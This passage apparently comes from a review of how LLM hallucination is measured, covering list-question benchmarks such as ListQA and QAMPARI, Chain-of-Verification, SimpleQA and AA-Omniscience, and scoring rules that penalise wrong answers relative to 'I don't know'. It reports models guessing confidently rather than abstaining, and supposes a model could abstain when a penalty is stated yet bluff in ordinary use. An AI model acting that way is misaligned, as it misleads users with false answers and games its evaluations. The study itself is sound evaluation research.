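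Prompt wording can have a very large effect when the source is removed. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested six models on questions about a database of facts. When the prompt contained no facts but still included an instruction to use only the supplied facts, the models' F1 was 0.035. A more permissive prompt raised it to 0.299 on the same questions. A tester who deletes the passages from MultiSpanQA but keeps an instruction to answer "based on the given context" would mostly measure how well models follow that instruction.

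### Later tests

The results are for models from 2023 and don't show how often current models hallucinate. Closed-book MultiSpanQA doesn't seem to have become a standard test. Wizwand's *Closed book Question Answering on MultiSpanQA (test)*, a page that tracks benchmark results, lists only the five from the original paper, though such trackers are incomplete and there may be others. The later MultiSpanQA results from Zhang and colleagues and from Lin and colleagues all come from models that had the passages.

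Chain-of-Verification has stayed in use longer than the closed-book MultiSpanQA test. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) includes the method in a benchmark of self-correction and also applies it to mathematics. When the method appeared, researchers already disagreed about whether models could correct themselves without outside help. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to do so on reasoning problems and sometimes got worse. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued in response that self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the model always picks the most likely token. Dhuliawala and colleagues met the second condition, and they used the factored variant to try to remove one source of bias.

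More recent results are mixed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small models judge their own answers to multiple-choice questions. This helped several of them identify which answers to trust on science questions. On questions about common misconceptions, the benefit varied with the model and sometimes with the prompt, and one model did worse with self-checks. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) instead trains the model to check its own answers. Each training example contains a first answer, a checking question, the reply to it, a second attempt at the original question, and a verdict on whether the answers agree.

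In the most direct recent test of Chain-of-Verification, *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) ran the method on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B with more than 500 chemistry prompts. Chain-of-Verification took four model calls per prompt and didn't solve hallucination for any of the types of claim they studied. A simpler instruction to review the answer made results worse for one type, the energy needed to form a compound, correcting 35 wrong answers but spoiling 55 right ones. When a program instead looked up the models' claims in databases and gave them the correct value after detecting a mistake, the share of wrong molecular formulas fell from 22% to 4%.

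One likely reason is that many of these facts were missing from the models' weights. The models made no formula errors on well-known compounds but got 58% wrong on the most recent ones. Asking again can't get a formula from a model that never learned it, and *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may then confirm the original mistake. Dhuliawala and colleagues had given the method a better chance by choosing MultiSpanQA questions that Llama was more likely to be able to answer. Some of the newer models also had few errors to correct. GPT-5.5, for example, initially got only 1% of its formulas wrong.

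Polat and colleagues also found that correct answers can fail to match the reference. Their program flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity. Of these, 107 were correct experimental values, flagged because the reference database contained calculated values, which are systematically lower.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, offer an explanation of when self-checking should help. They trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to judge whether a suggested answer was right before they could produce the answer themselves. They could do neither when they had too little training on a fact, and could usually do both once they had enough. Self-checking should therefore be most useful for facts that a model has learned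 well enough to judge but not yet to produce.

GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern with the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score about 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time when someone suggested it, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on the yes-or-no questions, so these rates aren't directly comparable either, but the model clearly had information about some scores that it couldn't produce. Davidson and colleagues didn't test Chain-of-Verification, which works better with open questions than with yes-or-no ones. Their experiments also revealed a weakness in yes-or-no checks. After further training replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer to an open question but accepted both versions as true.

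## List questions put to current models

The closed-book results on MultiSpanQA come from 2023 models, and many of its questions depend on a passage that those models didn't see. Newer list tests use questions that make sense on their own. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) uses Wikidata and Wikipedia tables to generate questions with at least five answers each, such as which players the Brooklyn Nets drafted. *RoMQA* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2022) groups related questions, such as those about pianists born in Paris and classical pianists born elsewhere, and scores each model by its worst result in a group.

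Early GPT models did badly on both tests when answering without sources. On QAMPARI, text-davinci-003 had a precision of 17.4% and a recall of 12.9%. RoMQA's questions have 109 answers on average, so Zhong and colleagues scored only the first ten names a model gave. On those, text-davinci-002 had a precision of 12.6%. They also report results for a "closed setting", in which the model picks from 100 candidate names, so it isn't a closed-book test. Accepting all 100 names gives an F1 of 33.5%.

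ListQA, which Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran published in October 2026, covers much newer models. It has 9,045 questions based on 3,765 Wikipedia tables, mostly about sport, entertainment, politics and films. The annotators' guidelines allowed 3 to 10 items per answer, but no answer has more than 8, and the average is 4.7. About 70% of the questions state a period, as in "Which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022?" The rest concern facts that can't change. An audit found errors in 1.7% of a sample.

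Simple questions require only a list, while complex questions also require details about each item. One complex question asks for every California stadium or arena with more than 15,000 seats that opened between 2017 and 2024, along with its opening year, city, capacity, type and home teams.

### From a list to a score

The prompt tells the model to write a numbered list of 3 to 10 items. Scoring then takes four steps:

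1. A program splits the reference answer and the model's answer into numbered items. It ignores anything the model wrote outside the list.
2. The program measures the word overlap between every model item and every reference item. It then pairs them so that the total overlap is as high as possible, with each item in at most one pair.
3. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reads the question and one pair at a time, and marks the model's item correct or incorrect.
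4. Any model item without a partner counts as incorrect. The program calculates precision, recall and F1 for each question, then averages the F1 scores over all questions.

The second step is an assignment problem, like giving each worker a different job at the lowest total cost. With 10 items on each side, solving it first means the judge reads at most 10 pairs instead of 100.

Suppose the question is which teams won a Super Bowl played between 2017 and 2021. The reference answer is the New England Patriots, the Philadelphia Eagles, the Kansas City Chiefs and the Tampa Bay Buccaneers. A model gives five items:

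| Model's item | Partner | Word overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NE Patriots | New England Patriots | 0.40 | Correct: the judge accepts the abbreviation |
| Philadelphia Eagles | Philadelphia Eagles | 1.00 | Correct |
| Kansas City Chiefs | Kansas City Chiefs | 1.00 | Correct |
| Eagles | None: the reference item already has a partner | – | Incorrect |
| Atlanta Falcons | None: no shared word | – | Incorrect |

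Three of the five items are correct, so precision is 0.60. The model listed three of the four reference items, so recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. If it hadn't repeated the Eagles, F1 would have been 0.75. One-to-one pairing stops a model from raising its precision by repeating a correct answer, but it also means that an item marked incorrect may be true. Here, the Falcons and the repeated Eagles are both marked incorrect, but only the Falcons are a factual error.

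The judge's instructions give "NE Patriots" as an example of an acceptable answer, but an abbreviation that shares no word with the reference item may never reach the judge. In the paper's example about the Silwerskerm Award, a model wrongly names *Wonderlus*, which was only a nominee. *Wonderlus* stays unpaired because it has no word in common with *Kanarie*, the only reference item left. "NYC" would presumably not be paired with "New York City" for the same reason. Such cases seem rare, since Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked 3,313 pairings by hand and found 3,303 correct.

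The instructions are less clear about extra details. The judge must reject information it can't check against the reference, but one example accepts "Malia Obama" with a date of birth that the reference doesn't contain. The judge could therefore mark a correct item as incorrect because it includes a true detail that wasn't requested. Human graders agreed with the judge on 92.8% of the same 3,313 items, and the judge was slightly stricter. The graders used the judge's criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the reference answers are complete.

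On complex questions, a model can lose credit for a whole item over one incomplete detail. Claude Opus 4.6 named three of the five California venues in the reference but got credit for only two. It gave the Golden State Warriors as the home team of the Chase Center in San Francisco but left out the Valkyries, a women's basketball team. The Warriors do play there, and the test's answers are meant to be correct as of the end of 2024, before the Valkyries' first season in 2025.

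The main score can also miss a false statement because the pairing ignores order, which matters in about 15% of the questions. GPT-5.4 mini was asked for the first five numbers that the Houston Rockets basketball team retired, in order of ceremony. It gave the right five numbers but put only one in the right place. Its F1 was 1.00, while its score on a separate measure that compares the lists position by position was 0.20.

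### Results from 2026

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested 34 models, some both with and without extended reasoning (written intermediate steps). They also gave nine models the Wikipedia page that the annotators had used. The table shows the average F1, in percent, for selected models.

| Model | Closed-book, no extended reasoning | Closed-book, extended reasoning | With the source page |
|---|---|---|---|
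| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not available | 60.7 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not available | 56.4 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 37.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 36.2 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 18.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | Not tested | 37.6 |

The two Gemini 3 models can't run without extended reasoning, and the researchers didn't test GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7 with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 24-point lead over GPT-5.4 therefore reflects differences in both model and settings. The settings probably explain only part of the lead, since reasoning added between 2.7 and 9.2 points among the eight models tested both ways. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 3.3 points, though the researchers limited its reasoning to 2,048 tokens.

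The Gemini 3 results come from preview versions tested by 21 April 2026. Nobody seems to have published ListQA scores for models released since then, so the table shows results as of early 2026 and probably understates what the newest models can do.

Every model did worse on complex questions than on simple ones, with GPT-5.4 scoring 24.9% and 44.5% respectively. Every model also did better on questions about facts that can't change than on questions limited to a period. The number of items in the answer mattered less. Scores for three-item answers were typically only 1 to 3 points higher than for longer ones.

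Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on 39.2% of the questions, meaning that the judge accepted nothing in its answer. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran attribute such zeros to answers without properly formatted list items, but this seems inconsistent with their figures. The model failed to write a list on only 1.5% of the questions and formatted its answer perfectly on 77.4%, so at least 16.6% of the questions received a perfectly formatted list with no accepted items.

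Reasoning can help a model interpret the question as well as recall facts. One complex question was who made up the "Midwest Regional Team" of a 2018 college basketball tournament, meaning the region's best players. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed colleges and scored zero. With reasoning, it listed players instead, naming four of the six correctly and adding one who wasn't on the team. Its F1 rose to 0.73, but some of that gain came from interpreting the question correctly.

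### What the source page changes

Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6% to 84.7% when it was given the source page. The task was otherwise the same, so the model still had to pick out the right items, leave out the wrong ones and write the list in the required format. The high score therefore shows that it could usually compose the list once it had the facts, and that its trouble in the closed-book test was mainly with producing them.

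The complex questions support this reading. In the closed-book test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.6 points lower on complex questions than on simple ones. When given the page, it scored only 3.2 points lower, so the extra structure had not made the complex questions hard for it. For Ministral 3 3B, a much smaller model, the gap instead grew from 4.6 to 15.0 points with the page, which suggests that it also struggled to assemble a complex answer from the facts in front of it.

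Giving the models the page also changed their ranking. Gemma 4 31B was 11 points behind GPT-5.4 mini in the closed-book test but nearly 5 points ahead with the page. A model can therefore score low on the closed-book test and still be good at reading and at writing lists.

The 50-point difference for Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't directly measure missing knowledge. The page contains the table behind the reference answer, so it also shows the annotators' wording and which items they counted. An answer from memory could be true and still disagree with that table. The comparison also can't separate facts the model never stored from facts it stored but failed to recall, because the page supplies both. Failed recall may account for much of the difference, since Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they were tested on. However, each of those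 facts had a single answer, and ListQA concentrates on events from 2017 to 2024, which may appear less often in training data.

Even with the page, Claude Opus 4.6 fell about 15 points short of a perfect score. Some of that gap comes from mistakes in composing the list, and some probably comes from mistakes by the judge or in the reference answers. The researchers also had no matching page for 2% of the questions.

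### Gaps in the reference and the reward for guessing

ListQA's reference answers may omit correct items that the source table lacks. Amouyal and colleagues estimated the size of this problem in QAMPARI. One of them spent up to 12 minutes on each of 200 test questions, looking for correct answers missing from the reference. The search added answers to 70% of the questions, with an average of 3.1 per question across all 200. Adding them raised the models' precision but didn't change their ranking.

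ListQA's references are probably more complete than QAMPARI's, because ListQA's questions are narrower and QAMPARI drops answers that its builders' program couldn't confirm in Wikipedia. But nobody has run a similar search on ListQA. Incomplete references matter more when estimating how often a model states falsehoods than when comparing two models, since both models lose credit for the same missing items.

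About 78% of the questions concern the United States. The tested models did worst on African and Asian topics, which make up a small part of the test, so the overall scores are a poor measure of performance on them. All the questions are in English, and some facts about other regions may be well documented only in local languages.

ListQA scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a list of five invented films. The prompt also specifies at least three items, which encourages guessing when a model can reliably name only one or two.

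F1 itself rewards guessing. If a model gives m items, the reference has n, and c of the model's items are correct, then

F1 = 2c / (m + n)

Adding one more item with probability p of being correct changes the expected score to 2(c + p) / (m + n + 1). This is higher than before whenever

p > c / (m + n)

which is half the current F1. Suppose a model has given one correct item and the reference has four. Its F1 is 0.40, so adding a guess improves the expected score if the guess has more than a 20% chance of being right. A model with an F1 of zero gains from any guess that could possibly be right. Someone who wanted to avoid false statements would make very few of these guesses. The weaker a model's list is, the more doubtful the items that F1 encourages it to add.

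### False items and omissions

Comparing precision with recall helps show whether a model mostly adds false items or leaves out true ones. For a single question, precision is higher than recall exactly when the answer has fewer wrong items than missing ones.

*SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, on facts about human genes that have several correct values, such as a gene's related proteins or alternative names. Precision was almost always higher than recall, which means the models omitted correct answers more often than they gave wrong ones. Across models, F1 also correlated more strongly with recall (0.96 to 0.97) than with precision (0.69 to 0.86). However, most of the questions were multiple-choice, so the models could choose wrong options but couldn't invent answers.

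Another multiple-choice test, *TCMQA* (2026), has 2,386 questions on traditional Chinese medicine, with an average of 3.5 correct options each. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, chose only 1.8 options per question, and most of those were correct. Gemma-3-12B chose 3.8, so even in this format, not every model chooses too few.

The balance looks different when models have to write the items themselves. The table combines results from several tests, in percent. The ListQA figures are based on human graders' verdicts on about 200 questions, half of them complex.

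| Task | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among options (TCMQA) | Qwen3.5-2B | 81.3 | 42.2 |
| Write down facts about a given subject (Beyond Questions) | GPT-5.4 | 62–69 | 34–47 |
| Write a list of 3 to 10 items (ListQA) | GPT-5.4 | 34.6 | 37.2 |
| Write a list of 3 to 10 items (ListQA) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.5 | 38.3 |
| Name one or more things (YAGO-QA) | Llama 3.1 70B | 32.7 | 31.9 |
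| The same, restricted to candidate names | Llama 3.1 70B | 50.0 | 42.6 |

The two GPT-5.4 rows are the most informative. Nearly two-thirds of the model's statements had support when it could choose which facts to state about a subject, but only about a third of its items were correct when it had to fill a particular list. Some of the difference comes from scoring. *Beyond Questions* compares each statement with the ten most relevant passages from a collection about the subject, so a true statement is less likely to be marked wrong than in ListQA, which uses a single table. The task probably matters too, because a model that chooses its own facts can leave out doubtful ones, while ListQA's prompt requires at least three items. GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.4 items per answer in the graded sample, compared with 4.7 in the reference answers.

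The last two rows come from El Hamdani and colleagues, who call their restriction to candidate names retrieval-constrained decoding. A program arranges the candidate names for each question in a tree of tokens. At every step, the model may choose only a token that continues one of those names. After completing a name, it can either stop or start another. The model therefore cannot give a name outside the list, which helps explain why precision rose by 17 points and recall by only 11.

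Llama 3.1 70B's F1 rose from 32.3% to 46.0% with separate candidates for each question. Most of that gain came from narrowing the choice, since F1 rose only to 35.8% when the researchers used one list of 3.6 million names for every question. The 35.8% is closer to a closed-book score because the longer list reveals little about the answer. The single list raised F1 more for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, from 20.8% to 29.1%, and separate candidates for each question raised it to 33.0%.

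The restriction can also make answers shorter. The reference lists four manufacturers of the Delta rockets. The restricted model gave only McDonnell Douglas, so its precision was 1 and its recall 1/4. Without the restriction, the model also gave United Launch Alliance, which is in the reference, and Lockheed Martin, which isn't. The restricted model can't abstain, however, because "I don't know" isn't among the candidates.

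Omissions were also the most common error in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, a closed-book test from August 2026 where models write their own answers. The three strongest models failed to give any verified account of a fact on only 2.2–2.7% of the questions, but they often gave one account and left out another. Reasoning didn't reliably help. In two of the paper's examples, a model gave both accounts without reasoning, but with reasoning it treated one as the consensus and left out the other.

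## Scoring wrong answers against "I don't know"

Accuracy counts only correct answers, so a false answer and "I don't know" have the same effect on it. Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. A has the higher accuracy, 60% against 50%, but it gives four times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, A scores 60 − 40 = 20 and B scores 50 − 10 = 40.

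If each wrong answer loses L points, A scores 60 − 40L and B scores 50 − 10L, so B ranks above A whenever L is greater than 1/3.

### Three hallucination rates

A "hallucination rate" is usually the number of wrong answers divided by some total, but researchers use different totals. Kalai and colleagues divide by all the questions. OpenAI's SimpleQA test reports the share of attempted answers that are correct, and the rest are wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) keeps that measure for a cleaned-up version of the test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides by the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

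| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 40/100 = 40% | 10/100 = 10% |
| Attempted questions | 40/100 = 40% | 10/60 = 17% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 40/40 = 100% | 10/50 = 20% |

Wrong answers as a share of all questions measure how often someone who asks gets a false answer. As a share of attempts, they measure how likely the model's answer is to be false when it gives one. As a share of questions not answered correctly, they measure how often the model gives a false answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't produce the right one. A model that never abstains scores 100% on this last measure, even if it gets 99 out of 100 questions right.

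### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024. Most of its 4,326 questions concern obscure facts, and an LLM judge marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test also has an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that are correct. With c correct answers, m attempts and N questions,

F1 = 2c / (m + N)

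This is the formula for lists, with questions in place of reference items. Model A gets 0.60 and model B gets 0.625, so F1 slightly favours the model that abstains. The same rule for guessing also applies, so model B should guess when it is at least 31% sure, while a model with an F1 of 0.20 should guess when it is at least 10% sure.

Haas and colleagues found many near-duplicates in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the test to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates, balancing the topics and checking sources, among other steps. While checking sources, they dropped 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That share is probably higher than in SimpleQA as a whole, because when choosing which duplicates to keep, they had preferred questions that three leading models all got wrong. A faulty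 reference answer can cause all three to be marked wrong.

They also set an acceptable range for numerical answers. For the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282, and the judge now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5% to 58.4%.

At least one mistake remains. One of the paper's example questions is about the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, but the answer given, 33.7738, is the city's longitude. The latitude is about 14 degrees south, so the judge would mark a correct answer wrong.

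Abstentions can be hard to recognise. To find difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had the original judge grade each response ten times, and then they read the responses whose grades disagreed most. One question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. A model replied that the series gives no exact number, though he had been there a very long time. The reference answer is seven, so the reply counts as a false answer if the judge calls it an attempt, and as an abstention otherwise.

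In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the other 27.9% of responses were false and how many were abstentions.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The questions were generated automatically from authoritative sources, and each requires a short, exact answer. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

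An LLM judge sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstaining (a). One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference is 24.8 million Btu per ton. "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The two main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model abstaining on every question would have come fourth.

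They placed Claude 4.5 Haiku among the models with "higher reliability" because its hallucination rate was 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5. But Haiku answered just 16% of the questions correctly, so it gave false answers to about 22% of all questions (26% of the remaining 84%). GPT-5 was right on 39% and wrong on about 49%. Leaving aside partially correct answers, 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were false. Haiku gave fewer false answers because it answered far fewer questions.

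In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy and so lowered most models' scores. The highest net scores on this version are 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. For two of these models, the remaining results can be calculated from the published figures, and these derived figures are marked "about".

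| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | about 59% | 68% |
| False, of all questions | about 5% | about 22% |
| False, of answers that were either correct or false | about 7% | about 24% |
| False, of questions not answered correctly | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

About three in four of Fable 5.1's answers were correct, even though its hallucination rate was 69%. It has higher accuracy than Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gemini 4 Carbon gives far fewer false answers and scores higher if the penalty for an error is more than about half a point.

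Fable 5.1's results come from more than one model, because questions flagged for safety can be sent to another. In its test of the earlier Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded such a switch in about 8% of tasks across its general index, mostly on scientific questions.

A newer model can answer more questions without becoming more reliable. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 on the original question set (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). These figures imply about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score stayed level. Anthropic describes a similar change in Mythos 5.1, which abstained less than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

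A low hallucination rate isn't enough to recommend a model either. On the original version, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It almost never gave a false answer when it lacked the right one, but the rate doesn't measure how many right answers it had.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The pretraining theorem explains why base models produce falsehoods, but developers could remove many of them in post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores discourage developers from doing so. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero. Any guess that could be right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", even a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

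This matters because developers use scores to choose training data, methods and which version of a model to release, not just to describe finished models. A change that turns doubtful guesses into abstentions loses the few guesses that would have been right, so it makes the model look worse.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other areas. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a judge rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

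Another of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. This calibration measure doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that gave only false answers, each with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the main benchmarks have to stop rewarding guessing, because adding a few hallucination tests won't change much until they do.

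One general ranking has moved in that direction. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis' overall index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Accuracy accounts for 10 of those 15 points, and 100% minus the hallucination rate accounts for the other 5. Model A would earn 6 points and model B 9. Answering one more question would raise B's expected total only if the answer had more than about a 56% chance of being right. Another 10% of the index still comes from a version of Humanity's Last Exam scored on accuracy.

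A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how accuracy can mislead. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and abstained on the rest. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, with 21.8% right against 20.2%, which shows that its lower accuracy in the first test came from guessing less often.

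GPT-5-mini also tended to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. Guessing added answers to 61.7% of the questions but raised the share answered correctly by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the new answers were right, compared with 43% of its original answers.

### Stating the penalty

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L and an abstention earns 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

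p − (1 − p) × L

from answering. This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer only if

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for an error (L) | Answer if the chance of being right is above (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2. This is a misprint, since their own formula, L = t / (1 − t), gives 3.

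The same threshold explains the result for models A and B. Suppose both models gave the same answers to the 60 questions that B attempted. A then got 10 of the other 40 right and 30 wrong, so 25% of its extra answers were right. Those answers raised A's score only if t was below 25%, which means a penalty below 1/3.

Instead of penalising errors, a tester can reward abstention by giving 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. This only rescales the scores, so the best strategy is the same. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model should answer when it is more than 75% sure.

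Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in entrance exams such as India's JEE and NEET. Candidates know the rule before they start. Kalai and colleagues want the same for language models, with the scoring rule written into each question, and call this an "open rubric". A tester can then raise the penalty and check whether the model abstains more often.

### The experiment with four models

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on all of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

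They began with the plain questions and no scoring rule. The published scores imply these percentages:

| Model | Right, false, abstained | Right, false, abstained with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 28, 1 | 61, 9, 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 44, 7 | 42, 14, 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 47, 4 | 36, 15, 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 30, 33 | 34, 20, 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the false answers from the first three models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained without the check, so most of its responses that weren't correct on SimpleQA Verified were probably false answers rather than abstentions.

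Next, they added the scoring rule to each question. These are the average scores per question when an error costs one point:

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule not stated, with the check | Rule stated | Rule stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

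Stating the rule helped every model, and Grok 4 gained 0.20 from the wording alone. The check improved the scores whether or not the question stated the rule, so a hidden penalty would also have encouraged developers to adopt the check.

The paper reports that the check helped at all four penalties, including zero. With no penalty, however, the researchers replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. This raised accuracy by 1 or 2 percentage points. That gain came from a second attempt at the question, so it doesn't show that a model can abstain and still reach the highest accuracy.

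The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A score is negative exactly when the share of attempted answers that are right is below t. At a penalty of 3, fewer than 75% of each model's attempted answers were therefore marked right, although each model was told to answer only if it was more than 75% confident.

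Faulty reference answers may explain part of this, especially at the highest penalty. With a penalty of L, a model that is always right scores 1 − e(1 + L) per answer if the judge wrongly rejects a share e of its answers. At a penalty of 9, it would score zero if the judge rejected one answer in ten. SimpleQA has enough ambiguous questions and disputed answers to make that a concern. At a penalty of 3, the judge would have to reject one correct answer in four to bring the score to zero, so negative scores at that penalty are better evidence of overconfidence.

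### Objections to penalising errors

People rarely tell a chatbot how much harm a mistake would do. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions penalties and still bluff in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated penalty are closer to real use. They suggest that tests could leave the penalty unstated and vary it with the situation, which would show whether a model can judge how serious a mistake would be. For example, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. But people would disagree about the right penalty for many questions, and stating it avoids that dispute.

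Any single penalty is also somewhat arbitrary, yet whether model A or model B scores higher depends on whether the penalty for an error is more or less than a third of a point. Testing at several stated penalties is a reasonable solution, because a model that adjusts its caution to the penalty can do well at all of them. Without a stated penalty, a model can only apply one level of caution, and no level is best for every scoring rule.

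Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out the imprecise and hedged answers a careful person would often give. "Sometime in autumn" may be a true and useful answer to a question about a birthday, and "I would guess Rome" is less misleading than "Rome". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the three categories as an improvement on two. A tester could also give some credit for true but less specific answers, as GRANOLA-EQ does.

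Accuracy scores reward guessing, but it is less clear how much they have shaped the models people use. They seem to be one influence among several. No models were trained in the experiment, so it showed that accuracy would count against a useful method, but not that developers had rejected such methods for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it had lower accuracy on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the plain questions. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate of 4% also suggests that developers can make a lot of progress in teaching models to abstain while most benchmarks still don't reward it.

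Models may also hallucinate less because they can answer more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis attributed Claude Fable 5's lead on AA-Omniscience in June 2026 mainly to higher accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy can't reach 100% in real use, because some questions can't be answered. They add that recognising its limits may be easier for a small model. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

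### Abstaining within a list

In a list, a model can abstain on one item and still give the others. F1 takes this into account only indirectly, since leaving out a doubtful item protects precision and risks recall. A stated penalty could apply to each item instead. With c correct items, w false items and n items in the reference,

score = (c − L × w) / n

A complete list with no false items scores 1, and an empty list scores 0. A model should add an item if its chance of being right is above L / (1 + L), regardless of how good the rest of the list is. Under F1, that threshold falls as the list gets worse.

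The two rules can rank answers differently. For the countries that border Luxembourg, "Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland" has an F1 of 0.57, and "Belgium" alone has 0.50. With a penalty of 1 per false item, the longer answer scores 0 because its two false items cancel the two correct ones, and "Belgium" scores 1/3.

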